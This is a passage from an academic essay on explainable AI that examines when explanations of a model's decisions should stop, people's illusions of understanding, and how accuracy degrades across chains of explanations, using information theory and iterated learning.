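She still doesn't know why the bank chose 40, but she has little to gain by finding out more. If she could learn for certain which hypothesis was true before choosing, she would do the extra work in one case and nothing in the other. Her expected utility would then be 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, only 0.2 more than she has now. Before she spoke to Bob, the same certainty would have raised it from 2 to 3. Watson and Floridi don't make this calculation, but it shows how stopping can be right for a purpose, because past some point getting another answer takes more effort than the answer could be worth. The calculation does, however, depend on her estimate of 0.9 being accurate.

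Watson and Floridi have shown that every round ends, but nothing guarantees that Alice will ever be satisfied. If she set strict limits, such as demanding perfect accuracy from a rule with one condition, she could play round after round until she gave up.

### Explanations as answers to someone's question

The idea that an explanation ends when it has served its purpose is older than machine learning. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question whose meaning depends on context. The context supplies a topic, a set of alternatives to it, and a relation that determines what kind of answer is relevant. If a father asks his son why the porch light is on, "because we're expecting company" is a good answer, while explaining the switch and the current would be cheeky. An electrician looking for a fault would want to hear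 about the switch and the current.

The topic of Alice's question is the bank's refusal of her application, the alternative is approval, and anything about her application that she could change is relevant. "Your income is not over 40" answers that question completely. If she then asks why the bank chose 40, she is asking a new question with a different topic.

Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), starts from the act of explaining, in which a speaker tries to make something understandable to an audience. He holds that whether people understand something depends on instructions about what kind of answer is acceptable. A patient may understand a diagnosis well enough to choose a treatment, while a medical student who gave the same account in an exam would fail. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* (explainable AI), names van Fraassen and Achinstein as the main pragmatic theorists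 of explanation, and complains that such theories tend to describe how people use the word "explanation" without much concern for how they ought to use it.

Where a scientific explanation stops often depends on the field. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe how biologists explain a phenomenon by the parts that produce it and what those parts do. The parts have parts of their own, so such explanations could continue for a long time. In practice they "bottom out" at components that the field treats as basic or unproblematic for its purposes. A neurobiologist explaining a nerve signal will stop at ions and large molecules and leave the structure of the ion to physicists.

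A field's stopping point is harder to abuse than Alice's, because one neurobiologist cannot move it to suit a weak explanation. But it does change over time. Páez takes an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt: seventeenth-century thinkers found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact, but after Newton's theory of gravity succeeded, action at a distance became the model of intelligibility. Páez also doubts that a neural network contains mechanisms in Machamer, Darden and Craver's sense, since its workings are mathematical rather than physical. Their point about stopping can still be applied to explanations of networks, but machine learning would need its own agreement about what to leave unexplained.

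### Stopping rules in formal dialogues

A program that explains things to people needs a rule for when to stop. Walton (2011), in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, divides an explanatory dialogue into an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage. The explanation succeeds if the explainer transfers understanding to the recipient. The two test this by switching to another kind of dialogue, an examination. For example, Bob might describe an applicant who earns 42 and ask Alice what the bank would decide.

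*Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) turns Walton's system into exact rules and proves that the dialogue ends under certain conditions. The recipient can ask for an explanation, say she understands it, or ask about a part she doesn't understand. Whatever she asks about goes on a list and comes off when she says she understands it. The explainer may not use anything on the list to explain something else, which prevents circular explanations. For example, Bob can't explain the refusal by a low credit score and then explain the low score by the refusal.

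The dialogue ends when the recipient says she understands the original statement, or when the explainer admits to having no explanation of it. Arioua and Croitoru prove that it ends after finitely many steps if the explainer has finitely many explanations, each of them finite, and nobody repeats a move or takes back a declaration of understanding. A recipient who keeps asking "why?" will therefore eventually exhaust the explainer's explanations, even if the subject could be explained further.

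The condition about taking nothing back is the doubtful one. Arioua and Croitoru recognise that someone may wrongly believe they have understood, and should then get a second chance, but they leave such cases out for simplicity. They also concede that an empty list can't prove that the recipient has understood.

In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) consider an explainer who may not be trying to help. In their example, a bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 that it would have lent to her if she had earned €100,000. This could be true even if the bank would have lent to a man who earned the same as she does. She wants an explanation because the decision doesn't fit what she believed about the bank, so a good explanation has to correct or complete those beliefs. It must also reveal any prejudicial factor that affected her.

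After each answer, she can accept it, ask for another change to her application that would have got her the loan, or challenge the bank. The game ends if she accepts or gives up, but she wins only if she has found the whole set of what-if statements that a good explanation requires. If she accepts the answer about €100,000, she loses.

How long it takes to win depends on the moves she has. If she can only ask for something new, an evasive bank can make her go through every possible change within a fixed distance of her application. With 20 yes-or-no features and at most three changed at once, that means 1,350 possibilities. If she can ask about a particular change, she can direct the search, but Asher and colleagues prove that the search is still computationally difficult. If she can make a challenge, she names the features that she thinks should have been enough, such as her salary, and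 the bank has to correct or complete her claim, in this case by adding that the salary is enough for a man. This is much faster, because the number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of statements she needs.

That speed comes from a rule that requires the bank to answer challenges cooperatively. A bank that wanted to hide its bias would not adopt the rule, so a court or regulator would probably have to impose it.

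### Do people stop too soon?

Asher and colleagues' game lets the recipient stop as soon as she accepts an explanation, whereas Walton wants someone to examine her understanding first. Psychologists have found good reason to side with Walton. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002) that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

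*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure for testing how well people judge their own understanding. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, with each step causing the next. For each of the four, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Across several versions of the procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the same overestimation of understanding in experts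 and children.

Rozenblit and Keil suggest that the illusion may be useful because there is always a deeper explanation to look for, and a feeling of having understood stops the search once a person has a rough causal outline. If they are right, people often stop because of this feeling rather than because they have reached Watson and Floridi's three limits, and they can stop at the wrong point.

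Some of the apparent illusion may come from how people interpret the question. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people can confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Likewise, someone who rates their understanding of a zip highly may be thinking of how to use it. A defender of pragmatic termination could say that such people stopped in the right place for their purpose and only misdescribed what they had learned. This defence applies to Alice if she only wants to get a loan, but not if she needs to predict what the model will do.

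Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who did need to predict a model. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees that used seven features to estimate the risk that a borrower would default. The explanations came from SHAP, a tool that divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded red or blue to show how much it raised or lowered the risk. They could also call up more requests and invent their own.

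Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online. They rated their understanding from 1 (able to name the features) to 7 (understanding how much each value matters and how the values interact), and rated it again after each stage. The table gives the mean ratings.

| Stage just completed | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
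| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test on the model's predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online ones rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. The online group's average final rating was also lower than its average before seeing any explanations.

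Writing an account clearly lowered the ratings only in the supervised group, and taking the test didn't lower them in either group. People could get most of the questions wrong without noticing until they saw the answers. The last drop may be partly modesty after a bad mark, which would affect people whether or not they had seen explanations. The test was also harder than anything Bob promises to prepare Alice for, because it covered applications from the whole range of risk, while each explanation dealt with a single case.

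Two more recent studies each looked at one side of this, one at how well people felt they understood and the other at how well they could predict. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), users reported understanding an AI system's decisions better, and trusting the system more, when a language model had written explanations of those decisions. Each extra point of reported understanding went with about 0.68 of a point of extra reported trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which participants estimated what an AI system would predict. Some received a single what-if case, such as Bob telling Alice that she would have got the loan with an income of 41, and others received a range of values. Only the ranges improved people's estimates significantly over those of a control group, although earlier researchers had found support for single cases.

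The two studies used different explanations and different people, so they can't show how far a person's sense of understanding differs from what they understand when tested. Chromik and colleagues measured both in the same people, so the objection depends mainly on their result.

The recipient is not always at fault. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews evidence that people can misread even highly comprehensible explanations, and traces some of the misreadings to what the explanations leave out. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* says that people may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust its source, and predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people's sense of understanding often does not match their actual understanding, possibly in science as well, in which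 case a whole field could stop seeking explanations too early.

### Can the limits correct for this?

Watson and Floridi's limits apply to Alice's errors, regardless of how satisfied she feels, which gives them a good answer to the psychologists. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, participants got about two thirds of the questions wrong. With an error limit of 5%, or even 50%, most of them would have had to continue, however well they thought they understood.

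Páez defends a similar standard. Following several philosophers of science, he treats understanding as an ability that people show by using what they know, for instance to predict what a system would do if something were different. Other people can test this ability without guessing what is in someone's head. The required level of performance can vary with the context, so a doctor has to do better than a curious visitor.

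The test has to be long enough, though. Someone who mispredicts Bob's model 30% of the time still has about a 6% chance of getting eight questions out of eight right. Alice would have to predict 59 randomly chosen cases without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that her error rate is below 5%, and few people who have just been refused a loan would answer that many questions.

Somebody also has to choose the limits. Watson and Floridi describe them as a budget of how much error, complexity and irrelevance the players will accept, and they let the players relax a limit that no explanation meets. This is sensible if Alice first demanded too much. But if she is tired, she could also relax her limits to fit whatever she has already heard, and then the explanation would again end because of how she feels. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration for a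 similar problem in science, so that researchers record their plans before they collect data. Alice could likewise write down her limits before Bob starts, and give a reason if she changes them. Heck also points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, since a complete one would require knowing every cause and condition. Everyone therefore has to stop somewhere, and stopping early involves an illusion of understanding only if people think they have gone further than they have.

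Alice can check some of the scores more easily than others. She can compare her predictions of Bob's model with his answers, but she can't check his model against the bank's herself, because only Bob can run the bank's model in the game. Watson and Floridi assume that he is devoted to helping her. A less devoted Bob could choose test cases to suit himself, for example by leaving out Dan and Ella.

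The relevance score does not protect her from overconfidence, because she calculates it from her own probabilities. Suppose she gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.6. She will still think the extra work is worth 5.2 and stop, but on the evidence it is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.8, well outside her limit.

There is some evidence that people can use explanations to catch a model's mistakes only when the task is easy. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations listing important features made people less likely to rely too much on AI in easy decisions, but not in hard ones. People usually want help with the hard ones. The limits can therefore keep Alice from ending too early only if someone with no stake in the result, who can run the bank's model, measures the accuracy for her.

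### Does anything go?

If Alice's purpose decides when an explanation is finished, an explanation may be good enough for her but not for her neighbour. Watson and Floridi consider the objection that this leaves no fact about which of two explanations is better. The objection depends on each event having exactly one true explanation, whoever is asking. They reply that even if there were such an explanation, it would often be useless. A full mathematical account of an image classifier would help most people less than a picture with the important pixels marked.

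Watson and Floridi then argue that the scores are objective once the players have fixed the inputs. Alice chooses her terms, options and limits, but she doesn't choose how often Bob's model disagrees with the bank's. They call this relationalism rather than relativism. Whether a coat fits similarly depends on who wears it, but is still a matter of fact.

The claim that any set of inputs gives a unique ordering of explanations goes a little too far. The bank's full rule is more accurate than "income over 40", but Alice can better predict the output of "income over 40", and neither is better overall until someone decides how much each score counts. This is a reason to state the weights openly, but it doesn't make all explanations equally good.

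In 1987, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon sharpened this charge against van Fraassen by objecting that he put no restriction on what the context could treat as relevant. If someone counts the influence of the stars as relevant, then a true description of the planets at John F. Kennedy's birth could explain why he died on the day he did. The explanation game is better protected against this objection because it requires every explanation to be at least roughly accurate about what the target model would do. If Bob told Alice that the bank refused her because of her star sign, she could ask him to change the sign and rerun the model, and the output would stay the same. Her purpose can select only among the things that affect the decision.

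An explanation chosen to fit what the recipient wants to know can still leave out something important. A bank that discriminates would benefit if its customers wanted to know only how much they had to earn, because none of them would ask about other factors. Asher and colleagues therefore require any adequate explanation to disclose prejudicial factors, whatever the recipient wanted to know. Under that rule, the woman earning €50,000 might be content with the answer about €100,000, but the bank would still have to tell her about any prejudicial factors.

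## What happens to accuracy when explanations are stacked?

Watson and Floridi compare a chain of explanations to a game of telephone, in which each player may mishear the message before passing it on. They expect the function at the end of a long chain to look quite unlike the original model. They don't estimate how fast this happens or ask whether it must. Both depend on what kind of mistakes the teams make and whether any team after the first can still consult the original model.

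### Accurate to what?

A team that meets the three conditions of the explanation game finds the best available explanations of the previous team's function, not of $f$. The tenth team could explain $f_{10}$ perfectly even if $f_{10}$ differed from $f$ in half of all cases.

Accuracy about the world is also different from accuracy about the model. A model that predicts whether borrowers will repay makes some mistakes. If a later team's function happens not to repeat one of them, it becomes less accurate about the model but more accurate about borrowers.

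Something like this happens in self-distillation, in which engineers train a new model on the predictions of an old one with the same design, and sometimes repeat the process. Researchers had often found that the new model did better on fresh data, although it had received no new information about the task. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, showed why this can happen. Each round removes some detail from the old model's predictions. In the first few rounds, much of that detail may be accidents of the training data, so losing it helps. Later rounds remove real patterns too, and the predictions get worse.

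The telephone comparison concerns accuracy about $f$, so the calculations below measure error against $f$.

### How errors add up

Let $d(f_j, f_k)$ be the share of cases on which two functions disagree, and suppose that each team's function disagrees with the one before it on at most a share $e$ of cases. If $f_{t+1}$, the function that $t$ teams have produced, gives a different answer from $f$ on some case, the answer must have changed at one of the links. The total disagreement therefore can't exceed the sum of the disagreements at the links:

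$$d(f_1, f_{t+1}) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{t} d(f_k, f_{k+1}) \;\le\; t\,e.$$

This holds no matter how the mistakes are related. The total reaches the maximum if every team errs on cases that no earlier team got wrong. But errors can also cancel. With yes-or-no answers, the second team restores $f$ completely if it reverses exactly the answers that the first team reversed.

The scores in the explanation game limit $e$. A team's function can differ from the previous one because Bob's model is wrong or because Alice mispredicts Bob's model, so $e$ is at most the sum of those two error rates. If Alice tolerates error rates of 12% and 5%, she might accept a link that is wrong in about 17% of cases. After six such links, the bound is 102%, so it no longer limits the error.

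We can be more exact if the mistakes are independent. Suppose that each team flips the previous team's yes-or-no answer with probability $e$, regardless of the case and of any earlier flips. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the answer after $t$ teams differs from the answer $f$ gives. The next team can pass on a wrong answer by flipping a right one or by leaving a wrong one alone:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-p_t)\,e + p_t\,(1-e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-(1-2e)^t\bigr).$$

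In an exercise from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, students prove the same formula for a row of noisy communication channels. The table compares the formula with the upper bound for $e = 0.05$.

| Teams | Highest possible disagreement with $f$ | Disagreement with independent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 32.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 49.7% |

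With independent flips, disagreement levels off at 50%, where the chain predicts $f$ no better than a coin toss. It grows more slowly than the bound because some flips undo earlier ones. Errors cancel less often when there are more possible answers. If each team misreports one digit in twenty and every wrong digit is equally likely, the error rate is about 39% after ten teams and approaches 90% as more teams are added.

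Independent flips probably describe most chains of explanations poorly, because people simplify systematically. If Bob leaves out a variable, he will tend to be wrong about the same kinds of cases every time. If Bob2 leaves out the same variable, he adds no new mistakes, because the function he is explaining already ignores it.

Each link may also be easier to explain than the last. The first team probably has the hardest job, because a thousand decision trees are much harder to explain than a one-condition rule. If the disagreement halved at every link, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, the total could never exceed 10%, however long the chain became.

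### When small errors hide a large one

The bound holds only if everyone measures errors on the same cases. In the explanation game, each Bob can give more weight to cases that resemble his own Alice's. The first team might be wrong about 5% of the cases near Alice but 40% of the cases near Alice2. If the second team adds a 5% error near Alice2, the total there could be 45%, although both teams reported 5%.

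Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, reach a similar result for explanations that are themselves causal models. They count such an explanation as valid if a change to it has the same effect as the corresponding change to the detailed system. Their error measure combines the mismatches over many such changes. In a chain of explanations, the total error is at most the sum of the links' errors, provided the changes used to test one link are compatible with those used to test the next.

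They also compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten simulated systems, each with a known correct explanation and some deliberately broken ones. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones, and only if the tester varied the parts of the system that the explanation left out. In one experiment, where a hidden variable influenced the result, the broken explanation's error was near zero under versions of their measure that didn't vary the omitted parts and near one under versions that did.

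This matters for a chain because a Bob who has dropped a variable may never think of changing it, so his link can look almost perfect when it isn't. If $e$ is badly measured, $t$ times $e$ is not a valid bound.

How error is measured matters too. Many models return probabilities, and statisticians often compare two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome, averaged using the reference model's probabilities as weights. The KL divergences of individual steps can add up to much less than the overall divergence. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give an example with two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. They simplify the model in two steps, removing the influence of one air conditioner and then the other.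 With both machines at their highest setting, the divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second. Between the original and the final model it is 1.52, more than twice the sum. They also show that the divergence of each step can be arbitrarily small while the overall divergence is arbitrarily large.

The weighting explains how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $f$ gives a patient a 10% chance of having a disease, the first team's function gives 1%, and the second team's gives one in ten million. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.14 at the first link and 0.11 at the second, but 1.29 from end to end. The error at the second link looks small because it is weighted by the first team's probability of disease, which is only 1%.

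Watson and Floridi let the players choose how to score mistakes, and mention cross-entropy as a common choice for classifiers. Cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that depends on the reference model alone, so it has the same weakness. Rischel and Weichwald propose a different measure, for which the errors at each step do limit the total error. In their example, the errors are 0.20 and 0.22 for the two steps and 0.37 overall.

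### What later teams can still learn about the original

Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much a later team could still find out about $f$, which a count of wrong answers doesn't show. It is the average amount by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If $f$ answers "yes" and "no" equally often, learning its answer removes one bit of uncertainty. When each team has an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer, the first team's answer still carries 0.71 bits of information about $f$'s answer. After five teams 0.27 bits remain, and after ten only 0.09, although two thirds of the answers are still right.

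The data processing inequality puts a general limit on what later teams can recover. Suppose that $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

To apply this to a chain, we treat $f$ as unknown, one of many models that the first team might have had to explain. The inequality then implies that $f_3$ cannot carry more information than $f_2$ about which model $f$ is. Bob2 can't use $f_2$ to recover anything about $f$ that Alice never learned, however skilled he is.

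This assumes that later teams have no other access to $f$. Bob2 meets this condition if he queries only $f_2$ and knows nothing else that depends on $f$, but not if he has seen some of the original model's decisions or read its documentation.

The inequality also allows information to stay constant; it only prevents a rise, so a chain of perfect copies satisfies it. Attard (2026), in *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft-Matter Systems*, lists the assumptions needed for a steady decline. Each stage must depend only on the stage before, each must multiply the information by a factor below one, and all these factors must stay at or below a fixed number that is itself below one.

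Noisy copying meets these requirements. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) explain in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* that flipping a yes-or-no answer with probability $\delta$ multiplies the information it carries by at most $(1-2\delta)^2$. If each link flips the answer 5% of the time, this factor is 0.81, so each link loses at least 19% of the information that reaches it. But if later links become more reliable quickly enough, the factors approach one and some information can survive indefinitely.

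Accuracy can rise along a chain of explanations even though information about the original model can't. Suppose that $f$ flags readings over 40, and the first team wrongly concludes that the limit is 41. The second team prefers round numbers, so it changes the limit to 40. Its function matches $f$ exactly, but only because its preference happened to suit this model. If the original limit had been 41, the same rounding would have introduced a mistake.

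### Why long chains drift towards what people expect

The second team in that example replaced what it received with something it found more natural. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved what happens when everyone in a chain does this. They studied how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In iterated learning, each learner receives data from the previous one, settles on a hypothesis about the rule behind the data, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next.

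Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every hypothesis $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before any data arrive. After seeing data $d$, the learner uses Bayes's theorem to work out the posterior, the updated probability of each hypothesis:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}, \qquad P(d) = \sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h').$$

The learner then samples from the posterior, so a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.7 gets chosen 70% of the time. In experiments, people often choose roughly in proportion to probability, which psychologists call probability matching.

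Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all the learners in a chain share the same prior, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches the prior probability of that hypothesis as the chain grows, regardless of where the chain started.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose that some learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. The data this learner produces then have probability $P(d)$, and the next learner chooses $h$ with probability

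$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h),$$

because the probabilities of all the possible data under $h$ add up to one. The prior therefore reproduces itself. The rest follows from a standard result about Markov chains, which are sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. They converge to such a self-reproducing distribution from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis can eventually give way to every other and the chain doesn't merely cycle.

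The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow is a simple example. Suppose people think it relies on either the animal (rule A) or the background (rule B). Everyone starts by giving A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, since A sounds more sensible. Each learner sees a single label for a photograph of a husky in snow. The label is "wolf" with probability 0.9 under rule B and "husky" with probability 0.9 under rule A.

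The true rule is B. If the first learner sees the label "wolf", the posterior probability of B is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69.$$

If the label is "husky", it is only about 0.03. The classifier produces "wolf" nine times out of ten, so the first learner ends up with rule B with a probability of about 0.63. That learner then labels a photograph for the next, and so on. After $t$ learners the probability is

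$$P_t(B) = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.532^{\,t}.$$

The table also shows a chain starting from a classifier that does rely on the animal, and one in which learners always pick the more probable rule instead of sampling.

| Learners | Chance of B: starts at B, learners sample | Chance of B: starts at A, learners sample | Chance of B: starts at B, learners pick the more probable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
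| 2 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Long run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

By the tenth learner, sampling has almost erased the difference between the two classifiers. That learner's description of either classifier would depend almost entirely on what people in the chain tend to believe.

Giving each learner more labels delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. If each learner saw five labels instead of one, the chance of B would be 0.85 after five learners, 0.73 after ten, and 0.21 after a hundred.

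When a chain of explanations drifts towards a shared prior, it produces the answer everybody already found plausible, so nobody has a reason to check it. Random errors may be easier to notice because they eventually produce answers that look random. Surprising explanations, such as the discovery that a wolf detector relies on snow, are most at risk from this drift, and they are often the reason for explaining a model at all.

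### Picking the most probable rule

Learners who always pick the more probable rule do better at first. The label "wolf" makes B more probable than A despite the prior, and "husky" makes A more probable, so each learner passes on the previous learner's rule nine times out of ten. This is equivalent to independent flips with $e = 0.1$, so the chance of B falls towards 0.5 rather than 0.2.

The exact prior makes no difference here unless A's is above 0.9. In that case, A would remain more probable even after the label "wolf", so the first learner would choose A whatever the classifier did, and B would disappear at once.

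Always picking the more probable rule can also exaggerate a bias. The two rules agree about a wolf in snow or a husky on grass, so a label for one of these photographs doesn't help a learner decide between them, and the learner chooses A because of its higher prior. If half of the photographs are like this and people start with the same prior of 0.8 for A, Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives A a long-run probability of about 0.92.

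Watson and Floridi require Alice to update her beliefs by Bayes's theorem, but don't specify how she then chooses a single model. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, she would choose the most probable one, so the result for learners who sample may not apply to her. Real people may behave more like those learners, since Kalish (2007) confirmed the predicted convergence in an experiment where people learned functions in a chain.

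The theorem also assumes that all the learners share a prior and know how likely each rule is to produce each answer. A doctor and a patient will often have different expectations about a diagnostic model, so there may be no single belief for their chain to approach. But if nobody after the first learner has access to the original, the data processing inequality still applies, so these differences don't restore lost information.

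Even a little access to the classifier changes the result. If each learner who samples also sees one label from the classifier, and treats it as evidence of the same quality as the previous learner's label, the chance of B settles at about 0.57 instead of 0.20. But a learner who saw only the classifier's label would choose B with a probability of 0.63, so in this example also learning from a long chain of predecessors makes the result worse.

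### When copying does no damage

Some explanations can pass through a chain unchanged. Suppose $f_2$ flags every reading over 45, and Bob2 looks for an explanation among rules with a single limit. If he knows the limit lies between 40 and 50, he can test the reading halfway between them, keep the half of the range that contains the limit, and repeat. After ten tests he knows the limit to within 0.01. If Alice2 learns the limit equally well, $f_3$ is practically the same as $f_2$.

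A fixed point of a procedure is a function that the procedure returns unchanged. When a chain reaches one, its disagreement with $f$ stops growing. The first team may have made a serious mistake by reducing a complicated model to one limit, but later teams that use the same kind of rule need not add to it. The wolf example also has fixed points if nobody mislabels a photograph and the two rules disagree on every photograph, because a single label then identifies the rule with certainty and every later learner keeps it.

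How a chain of explanations enforces simplicity partly determines whether it has a useful fixed point. LIME penalizes a model only for exceeding a limit on features, so if its first linear model uses five features, another linear model with the same limit can reproduce it exactly.

The self-distillation that Mobahi and colleagues analysed has a penalty that never stops acting. A model in their analysis is a weighted sum of simpler patterns, called basis functions. Each round multiplies the strength of a pattern by

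$$\frac{d}{c+d},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the penalty and $d$ is larger for patterns that the penalty favours. If $c$ stayed the same, a pattern with $d = 9c$ would keep 90% of its strength in each round, and one with $d = c$ would keep half. After ten rounds the favoured pattern would have 35% of its original strength and the other about 0.1%. In the actual procedure $c$ changes from round to round, but Mobahi and colleagues prove that the outcome is similar. Fewer and fewer patterns make a noticeable contribution, until the model collapses and returns zero for every input. A chain of explanations would behave in the same way if every team preferred a slightly simpler account than the one it received.

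Exact translations don't reduce accuracy either. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit and then to kelvin causes no error beyond rounding. The same is true of causal models. Rischel and Weichwald cite a proof by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues that if one model translates exactly into a second, and the second into a third, then the first translates exactly into the third.

An exact translation may still leave out detail. For example, a simplified medical model might use total cholesterol in place of two separate kinds. This is exact only if every combination with the same total has the same effect. The simplified model can't be used to study either kind separately, but the predictions it does make are correct.

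The most reliable way to stop errors from building up is to fit an explanation directly to $f$, which leaves only that explanation's own error. If the teams in the table of independent flips did this at every fifth link, disagreement would never exceed 20.5%. People could also measure the error of the whole chain, instead of estimating it from the links, by comparing the chain's answers with those of $f$. A thousand randomly chosen cases would usually give the error rate to within about three percentage points. Both methods require access to the original model, which its owner may have kept secret or replaced.

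### Does degradation answer the regress?

Watson and Floridi use the telephone comparison to reassure readers that a strange result at the end of a long chain is not a sign of a fault. But the loss of accuracy can be serious even when it is predictable. A patient who wants to know why a diagnostic model gave a certain result, but can reach only the tenth person in a chain of explanations, is still left with an unreliable account.

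The loss of accuracy doesn't matter to someone like Alice2, who asked about $f_2$ itself. Whether or not accuracy degrades, the regress is harmless because each game answers a question about its own function. The telephone comparison only describes what happens to people who use the answer for a different question.

Degradation keeps the regress going, because a perfect copy of $f$ would not be a new function. A chain that reaches a fixed point therefore produces no more new functions, although another game can still be played. Reaching a fixed point answers the regress better than the telephone comparison does, but this answer applies only when people can learn and pass on a rule almost without error.

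Noisy learners never reach that point. In the wolf example, the chance that a learner chooses B settles at 0.2, but the rule can still change from one learner to the next. About 9% of learners who hear from someone with rule A choose B, and about 37% of those who hear from someone with rule B choose A. In the long run, the rule changes at about 15% of the links, so an inquirer who has understood one learner may still need a new explanation for the next.

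## Do real chains of learners lose the original?

The calculations so far assume that learners follow Bayes's theorem exactly or make mistakes at random, but real people and trained models may do neither. Researchers have put both people and models into chains, though mostly to study language, culture or training methods rather than explanation. Many other experiments test a single link, in which a student sees explanations of a target model and then tries to predict its outputs. These are the closest to the explanation game, and they give an idea of how much error the first link of a real chain would contain.

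### How much does one explanation help?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation of two models on 32 undergraduates. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. In the main test, the students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. The test included enough of the model's mistakes that students could not do well just by deciding for themselves whether a review was positive.

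Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for census records. LIME's explanations raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for census records, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20, but by only 1 point for reviews. A method that explains a case by its resemblance to stored examples raised accuracy by nearly 10 points when students had to predict the effect of changing an input. No other gain was clearly larger than chance would produce. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so chance alone could account for one of these two gains. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, which fits what Chromik and colleagues found about people's sense of understanding.

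People can study only a few dozen examples, so Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used models as students. Each explanation marked the tenth of the words in a film review that mattered most to the target model. The student saw these marks while it was learning but not during the test. Otherwise a worthless explanation could give the answer away, for instance by marking the first words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one. The score is the simulation accuracy, which is the share of new cases on which the student and the target agree:

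$$A(h, f) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{h(x) = f(x)\}\bigr] = 1 - d(h, f).$$

The bracket is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't. This compares $h$ with $f$ directly, which the explanation game never does.

After training on 1,000 reviews without explanations, one student matched the target's output 91.5% of the time. The best explanations, which used the target's internal weighting of the words, raised this to 93.9%. LIME's explanations made no real difference. The gains shrank as students saw more examples, and in a question-answering task they had disappeared by 16,000 examples, presumably because a student can learn the pattern from enough outputs without explanations.

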